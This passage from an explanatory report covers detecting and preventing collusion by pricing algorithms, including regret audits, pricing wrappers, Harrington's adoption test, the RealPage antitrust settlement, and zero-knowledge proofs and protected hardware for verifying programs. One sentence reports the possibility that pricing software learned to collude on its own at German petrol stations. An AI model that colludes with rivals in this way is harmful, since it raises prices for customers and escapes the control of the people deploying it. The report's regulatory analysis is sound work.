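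The log must also be accurate. If seller 1 in the worked example used only the prices 0.60 and 0.52, it could hide its regret by reporting a 40% chance of a sale at 0.52 instead of 42.2%. The lower price would then appear to earn 0.168, less than the 0.171 the seller earned at 0.60. An auditor can check the reported sales against payment records, which are harder to falsify. There is no such outside record of the probabilities with which the program chose each price, though Hartline and colleagues believe cryptography can prove the seller drew its prices as it claimed.

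Another assumption is that the seller's cost stays the same throughout. A petrol station's wholesale price changes often, and assuming a single cost could make its sensible price changes look like mistakes. The auditor could divide the log into periods with similar costs, but each period would contain less data.

A seller can also fail the test without colluding, by pricing badly. Hartline points out that a seller who commits to a high price so that others will follow looks the same as one who has no idea what the right price is, so both fail. Hartline and colleagues see little harm in this, because a business has no good reason to use a program that loses money when better ones are available.

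One such method, exponential weights, gives each price a weight that rises with the profit it would have earned, and posts each price with probability proportional to its weight. In a simple version, every weight starts at 1 and doubles each time its price would have succeeded. If $18 would have succeeded three times and $20 once, their weights are 8 and 2, and the program posts $18 with 80% probability in the next round. This method controls only best-in-hindsight regret, but a standard conversion turns it into a program whose calibrated regret shrinks towards zero whatever the rivals do.

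The argument is weaker for sellers with good reasons to give up profit today. A new shop may charge less than the price that would earn it the most now, to attract customers who will return. A factory with a backlog may charge more, because extra orders would raise its later costs. Both have regret by the audit's measure, which counts only immediate profit.

### Correcting prices before they are posted

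In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) propose using regret to prevent collusion instead of detecting it afterwards. Each seller would enclose its pricing software in a second program, called a pricing wrapper. The software recommends a price, and the wrapper decides which price to post, using a record of past costs, recommendations, posted prices and profits. The wrapper requires no information about how the software works.

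The wrapper tracks two kinds of regret at each level of cost: the extra profit the seller would have earned by replacing a posted price with another fixed price, and the extra profit it would have earned by following the software's recommendations. Existing methods can drive both towards zero over time if the wrapper experiments enough to estimate what other prices would have earned. If the software's advice is better than any fixed price for each level of cost, the wrapper ends up following it most of the time.

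Collusion becomes difficult because punishing a rival usually costs the punisher money. In the earlier test with a one-day price cut, program B charged $14 for three days after the rival had gone back to $20. Its seller earned $400 a day during that time, but would have earned $900 a day at $19. A wrapper would learn to override such prices. Without the threat of punishment, rivals could undercut high prices, and their own wrappers would lead them to do so.

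An authority would only have to check that every seller's wrapper was working, without approving any pricing software in advance. The wrapper also records the seller's cost each time, so it handles changing costs better than the audit does. But it relies on the seller to enter those costs truthfully, and a seller could still keep its prices high by inflating them.

Chassang and Ortner acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the very long run, and that nobody knows how long that would be in a realistic market. Until then, punishments may still work. They also discuss sellers with legitimate long-term aims. A manufacturer might, for example, keep its prices high as long as its market share does not fall. Protecting market share can be sensible when large-scale production is cheaper, but the policy also amounts to a threat of a price war against any rival who wins customers by charging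 less. A wrapper that allowed for such aims might therefore permit the punishments it was meant to prevent.

### When competitors buy the same software

Both the audit and the wrapper treat each seller separately. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that audits of single sellers can miss coordination between them. An authority therefore also needs methods that compare sellers, especially when many use the same supplier's software.

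Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, offers a test meant to reveal whether competitors agreed to adopt a supplier's pricing software or each decided independently. The test relies on how the supplier would design the software in each case.

If firms decide independently, each will pay at most what the software adds to its profit. If the software charged high prices on average, the firms that bought it would benefit from one another's high prices, but a firm that refused to buy would benefit even more, because it could undercut them. High average prices would therefore make the software harder to sell. In Harrington's model, the supplier keeps the average price at the competitive level and makes the software valuable by adjusting prices to changes in demand.

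If the firms have agreed to adopt the software, the supplier need not worry about refusals and can maximise the adopters' profits as a cartel manager would. As more firms join, fewer are left to undercut them, so the cartel's most profitable price rises. The figures below are invented but follow this pattern.

| Share of firms using the software | Adopters' average price, independent decisions | Adopters' average price, agreement |
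|---|---|---|
| One third | $40 | $43 |
| Two thirds | $40 | $48 |
| All | $40 | $55 |

To apply the test, an authority estimates how adopters' prices change with the share of firms that have adopted the software, across local markets or over time. It needs to know which firms use the software, what they charge and what other factors affect prices, such as local demand. It does not need the source code, the probabilities behind each price or each seller's exact cost.

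The result could mislead if early and late adopters differ in ways that affect their prices. If firms with high costs adopt first, average prices will be high while few firms use the software and may not rise when firms with lower costs join, so the test could miss an agreement. Differences in timing are harmless if they are unrelated to prices, for example because the supplier has too few staff to install the software everywhere at once.

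Harrington cites the study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues as a first application of the test. The study found that stations using pricing software charged higher average prices where more stations had adopted it, which is the pattern that points to an agreement. But if the software learned to collude by itself, as Assad and colleagues thought possible, prices might also rise with adoption even though no station had agreed to anything with the supplier.

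Calder-Wang and Kim's research on American apartment rents illustrates why an authority should not condemn shared pricing software outright. Buildings that used the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in busts than other buildings did, as one would expect if the software helps managers respond to demand. But wider use of the software could also raise rents, including in buildings that did not use it.

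Harrington presents the test as circumstantial evidence, to be combined with other evidence of an agreement. An authority could therefore use it today to help prove an illegal agreement. This gives it a legal advantage over the regret audit, which a seller can fail without having agreed to anything.

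## Rules on inputs, and proofs that keep the code secret

An authority can make a pricing program easier to check by restricting the data it may use. The US Justice Department did this in its settlement with RealPage, the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for ordinary apartment buildings. Landlords who use the software give RealPage access to their leases, occupancy figures and actual rents, which can be lower than advertised. The department sued in August 2024, alleging that RealPage used this confidential data to recommend rents to competing landlords, and that the landlords had in effect agreed to align their prices.

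RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026; MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 18 May 2026).

### The rules for RealPage

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) treats two stages separately. In training, RealPage analyses past records to build models that predict, for example, how likely a tenant is to renew a lease. In "runtime operation", the software uses those models to recommend a rent for a particular building. The main rules are:

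| What the software does | Rule |
|---|---|
| Recommends a rent | It may not use confidential data from buildings with other owners |
| Learns from other owners' confidential records | The data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Learns how location affects demand | RealPage's three current models may distinguish states but no smaller areas, and new models may not distinguish even states |
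| Limits how fast a recommended rent can change | The limits on rises and falls must be equal, and the landlord chooses them |
| Recommends a rent outside the market range | The landlord must be able to let rents go as far below the range as above it |

The age limit lets a model learn how tenants respond to rent increases without using the rents that competing buildings currently charge. If RealPage puts a new model into use on 1 September 2026, it may train the model on a one-year lease signed in July 2025, which has ended, but not on a two-year lease signed the same month, which is still running. If RealPage uses a database backup that is at least 16 months old, however, no lease in it counts as active. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, justifies this exception with official figures showing that only about 7% of leases run for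 more than 12 months.

The rule on market ranges addresses a bias that the department found in the software. RealPage calculated a range from competitors' rents and let its recommendations rise above the top but never fall below the bottom. If the range is $1,800 to $2,200 and the software can go 10% above it, to $2,420, the landlord must now have the option of letting it go 10% below, to $1,620.

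The ban on competitors' data at runtime has exceptions. For a building with less than two years of its own records, RealPage may use another owner's, but only if the building's owner has no comparable building and the records come from a different urban area. RealPage may not use the same records for different owners in one area. It may keep using some survey data from before 30 September 2024. The ban doesn't cover information about competitors that a landlord finds and types into the software.

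### Following the data through the code

An auditor can check a ban on certain inputs even if a neural network sets the price, because a network can use only the numbers it receives. The auditor begins at the line of code that collects the inputs and follows each one back through calculations and database queries to its source. Three inputs to an invented rent program might turn out like this:

| Input | Source | Allowed? |
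|---|---|---|
| Vacant apartments in the building | The owner's own records | Yes |
| Lowest advertised rent nearby | A public listings website | Yes |
| Average rent nearby | Leases that other landlords uploaded | No |

If none of the inputs carries a competitor's confidential data, no set of weights can make the price respond to changes in that data. The auditor can test this by changing every other owner's confidential rents in a copy of the database, leaving everything else alone and running the program again. Apart from the permitted exceptions, every recommendation should be exactly the same. The experts in the Trivago case argued over how much each input mattered, but an auditor enforcing a ban doesn't have to settle that question, because any change in the price, however small, is evidence of a breach.

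Training is harder to check because the training data affects the weights in ways that nobody can work out by reading them. The auditor has to examine the training records and the code that selects them, such as the line that discards leases less than 12 months old. To confirm that RealPage used those records, the auditor can repeat the training with the same code, data and random numbers and compare the weights. Small differences may be harmless, since some hardware gives slightly different results each time.

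The rule on location is harder to apply. An auditor can easily see whether a model receives a postcode, but a combination of other inputs, such as a building's local tax rate and its distance from the sea, might identify a city just as well. The judgment covers such cases by banning models that "can identify geographic effects" below the permitted level, whatever their inputs are called, so the auditor has to study what the model learned.

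The judgment provides for a monitor, whom the department selects and RealPage pays, to serve for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The monitor can interview employees, hire consultants, and obtain documents that show how RealPage trains its models and sets prices. The monitor can also obtain the code and "pseudocode", a description of the program's steps in ordinary language, or inspect them at a place the government chooses. By contrast, the protective orders described earlier often leave the code at the office of the owner's lawyers. RealPage can object to the monitor's actions only on grounds of malfeasance.

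The department has its own right to inspect the code. Unlike European supervisors under the AI Act, it and the monitor don't have to try other methods first. The judgment does not mention weights, but the department may copy any RealPage data related to the judgment, which should include them. Neither the department nor the monitor may share what it learns outside the executive branch, except in legal proceedings or where the law requires it. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

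### What the critics objected to

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that promotes competition, welcomed the settlement's aims but doubted that its terms would achieve them. One of its concerns was the data that landlords enter themselves. In a city with a handful of large landlords, one could collect its competitors' plans and enter them into the software, which could use them to recommend a rent. The institute also wrote that RealPage could train its models on such data, but the judgment's text forbids that. The 12-month exception applies only to data that RealPage gets from the other owners.

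The institute also found an ambiguity in the central ban. The judgment protects the data of "unaffiliated" properties, meaning those whose owner differs from the owner of a "subject property". A subject property is one that receives RealPage's recommendations. If the term refers to one building at a time, the ban covers every competitor's data. If it refers to all of RealPage's customers together, the ban protects only landlords who are not customers, and RealPage could go on pooling its customers' data. An auditor who found code that used one customer's data to produce another's recommendations would therefore have found a breach only under the first reading.

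A further objection is that restricting data does not stop RealPage from giving competitors the same pricing rule. The institute imagines RealPage recommending an arbitrary 20% increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord could safely raise rents by 10%, knowing that its competitors had probably received similar advice. RealPage would use no confidential data, so an auditor who traced the inputs would find nothing wrong. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, called the settlement a "sham", objecting that sellers can also fix prices with public data. Common Dreams reported his criticism and RealPage's view that the terms "bless the legality of RealPage's prior and planned product changes".

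The Justice Department received eight comments on the settlement and stood by it in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published on 8 May. The department's earlier explanation answers some of the objections. RealPage is not allowed to show one landlord what another has entered, so such data should not spread through the software. The explanation also describes the runtime ban as covering competing landlords' data in general, which fits the stricter reading of "subject property". Under the judgment, the court must interpret the terms in light of their purpose and may enforce even a term that is not "clear and unambiguous on its face". RealPage would therefore have trouble defending the looser reading.

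The department's answer to the objection about shared pricing rules is weaker. Landlords set their own limits on price changes, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one. But the institute points out that a recommendation can influence a landlord who does not accept it in full, as in the example of the 10% increase. It asked the department to keep monitoring rents as well as RealPage's conduct. The judgment lets the department ask the court for further measures within five years if the original ones prove inadequate.

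The age and location rules may also hurt renters. The institute observes that a model trained on old, statewide data will be slower to respond to a local fall in demand. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents fell more in busts at buildings with pricing software, and the rules could weaken this benefit. RealPage can compensate with recent public data on rents and vacancies, though that would also make the restrictions less effective.

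### Stricter rules for some landlords

The department has also settled with several landlords in the case, and some of the terms are stricter. Another Justice Department *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars LivCor, which manages apartments and has its own pricing software, from training that software on outside landlords' confidential data of any age. LivCor may pool records from buildings it manages for different owners only if the records contain no rents, discounts, occupancy rates or other pricing terms. The ban on outside data is easier to check than RealPage's rule, because the auditor does not have to work out how old each record is or whether a lease has ended.

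*Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026) reported that Greystar won approval for its settlement on 2 March 2026. Greystar manages over 820,000 rental units, according to Courthouse News. In July and September the Justice Department filed proposed judgments for two more landlords, Willow Bridge and Pinnacle. The definition of public data has also become more detailed. In one of the later landlord judgments, the Justice Department specifies that information is not confidential merely because people have to pay for a subscription to see it.

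These federal settlements change how landlords set rents, but states and renters have also sought money. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge approved the agreement in June 2026 (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). Renters who sued separately will receive nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, November 2026).

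If LivCor wants to use another company's pricing software, it generally has to get the supplier to certify that the software follows the rules. RealPage's software needs no certificate now that the court has approved RealPage's judgment, because the monitor checks it. For any other supplier, the certificate is a promise by a company that wants to make a sale. Cryptography can let the supplier prove such a statement without showing anyone its code.

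### Why publishing the code is not the answer

Kroll and colleagues set out this idea in their 2017 article *Accountable Algorithms*, which deals with automated decisions in general. They argue that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary to hold the people who use it accountable.

Publishing the code is not sufficient, partly because readers may not understand it and cannot tell whether the published program is the one that set the price. A seller could publish the bookseller's harmless rule and run something else. Even the right code may not reproduce a price that depended on random numbers or on data nobody kept.

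A company can prove particular facts about a program without revealing its source code. Kroll and colleagues focus on what they call procedural regularity, which means that a company applied the same rule to everyone and chose it before knowing whom a particular decision would affect. In pricing, proving this would show that a seller did not look at a customer and then switch to a program that charges more.

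### One price quote, step by step

A cryptographic commitment is a short published string of characters that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. To make one, the seller adds a long random number to the file and puts both through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a string of, say, 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who wanted to know a book's cost could calculate the strings for all 10,000 amounts up to $100 and see which one matched.

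Suppose the bookseller from the beginning, whose price never drops below cost plus two dollars, wants to prove that it treats all customers alike. A quote could then work as follows:

1. On 1 March the bookseller publishes a commitment to its program.
2. On 10 March a customer asks for a price. The book costs the seller $9.00 and the cheapest rival charges $10.50, so the program sets a price of $11.00.
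3. The bookseller gives the customer the price and a second commitment, which fixes the two figures the program used.
4. The bookseller also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The statement is that the program fixed on 1 March, given the figures fixed on 10 March, produces $11.00.
5. The customer's software checks the proof.

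The next customer's proof refers to the same commitment of 1 March. If every price comes with such a proof, the same program set them all. The bookseller can still change its program, but it has to publish a new commitment, so everyone can see when the program changed. The commitments must appear in one public place, since otherwise the bookseller could give each customer a different one.

The proof does not hide information that the price reveals, so a rival who knows the rule may still be able to work out the cost.

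### How a proof can keep a secret

A seller can prove something about a number without revealing it, as a small example based on a method by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows. The seller claims to know a secret number x for which 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The secret is 7, because 2⁷ is 128, or 5 × 23 + 13.

- The seller picks a second secret number at random from 0 to 10, say 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.
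- The auditor picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
- The seller calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and subtracts 11 as often as possible, which leaves 3. This is harmless because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The seller sends the 3.
- The auditor checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 8.

Someone who did not know the secret could prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges, so their chance of passing ten rounds by luck is about 1 in 26 billion. The auditor learns nothing about the 7 from the answer, because the seller added a fresh random number, which made every answer from 0 to 10 equally likely. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trial and error, so real systems use numbers dozens or hundreds of digits long.

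To prove something about a program, the seller first translates each step into conditions on hidden numbers. The bookseller's price p is the larger of two amounts: a, the rival's price less ten cents, and b, the cost plus two dollars. That is true exactly when three conditions hold:

p ≥ a,  p ≥ b,  and  (p − a) × (p − b) = 0

In cents, p is 1,100, a is 1,040 and b is 1,100. The differences p − a and p − b are 60 and 0, so their product is 0. If the bookseller had charged this customer $11.50, the differences would have been 110 and 50 and their product 5,500, so the bookseller could not have produced a valid proof.

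The same translation works for a neural network. Each hidden unit in the small pricing network also takes the larger of its total and zero. The conditions cover 128 such choices, 6,336 multiplications and the selection of the highest score. The auditor does not need to understand the weights, because the proof shows only that the seller used them correctly.

Programs that set some prices at random need one more step, because a seller could otherwise redraw until it got a price it liked. The seller commits to a number from 0 to 99, the authority then announces one of its own, and the last two digits of the sum decide the price, so neither side can steer the result. If the seller's number is 37 and the authority's is 85, the sum is 122 and the draw is 22. Such draws would give the regret audit the reliable record of probabilities it lacks. The seller could also prove that its calibrated regret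 is below the limit without handing over its log.

### The price of a proof

Checking a proof can be quick, but making one takes far more computing than setting the price. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 100,000 times as much. The small network would then need about 630 million multiplications per quote, which a laptop could manage. A language model with ten billion weights does roughly ten billion multiplications for every word it writes, so proving one word would take about a million billion. A seller whose agent writes a page of reasoning before each quote could hardly prove every price.

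The seller can avoid most of this cost by committing to the inputs of every price but proving only a sample of the prices. The authority picks the sample after the commitment, when the seller can no longer change the inputs or the program. As with random testing, a few hundred proofs would probably expose a seller that used a different program for 1% of its prices.

Proofs can cover training too. In ZkAudit, a protocol Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, a company publishes commitments to its training data and model weights, along with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. The company can then answer an auditor's questions about either and prove the answers correct. The protocol keeps the data and weights secret but reveals the network's structure. The researchers demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are much smaller than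 the language models some sellers now use.

A supplier of rent software could use such a protocol to prove that every training record was at least 12 months old. But each retraining would need a new proof, and training involves many more calculations than setting a price.

### Audits inside protected hardware

Specially designed chips are an alternative that adds much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Such a chip can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. It then signs a statement that identifies the program by its hash code and confirms that this program produced the result. Because the chip runs the program normally and adds only encryption and a signature, the method is feasible for large models.

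Protected hardware can also hide the seller's weights from the authority and the authority's test cases from the seller. Each side loads its own data into the chip, which releases only the test results. The seller cannot train its program to pass tests it never sees. If the chip also runs the seller's real pricing, the signed statements show whether the program that was tested is the one that sets customers' prices.

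The weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but a signed statement depends on the manufacturer and on the physical security of a machine that may be in the seller's building. In 2018 researchers extracted signing keys from Intel's protected hardware with an attack called Foreshadow. With such a key, a dishonest seller could sign statements about programs that never ran. The hardware therefore suits routine checks better than cases where a seller could gain millions by cheating.

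### What remains unproved

Someone still has to choose which property the seller must prove. In the American Antitrust Institute's example, RealPage recommends a 20% increase to every landlord in a city. The company could publish a commitment to that program and prove that it applied the same rule to every building and used no confidential data. Procedural regularity protects people from being singled out, but a cartel can treat all its customers alike. An authority that wanted to forbid punishment of price cuts would still have to define punishment exactly, which is as hard for a proof as for a ban.

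The data may also be false. The bookseller's proof shows only that the program received a cost of $9.00. If the book cost $9.00 but the seller entered $12.00, the program would charge $14.00 and the proof would still be valid. A wholesaler could sign its invoices electronically so that the seller could prove the cost came from a signed invoice, but the wholesaler might later rebate part of the price. A landlord could also enter a competitor's confidential rent and label it as an advertised one. To catch that, an investigator would have to compare the figure with the advertisement or ask the competitor.

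A seller can also set some prices by hand or with a different program and provide no proof for them. The authority can detect this by comparing the number of proofs with the number of sales in the seller's payment records.
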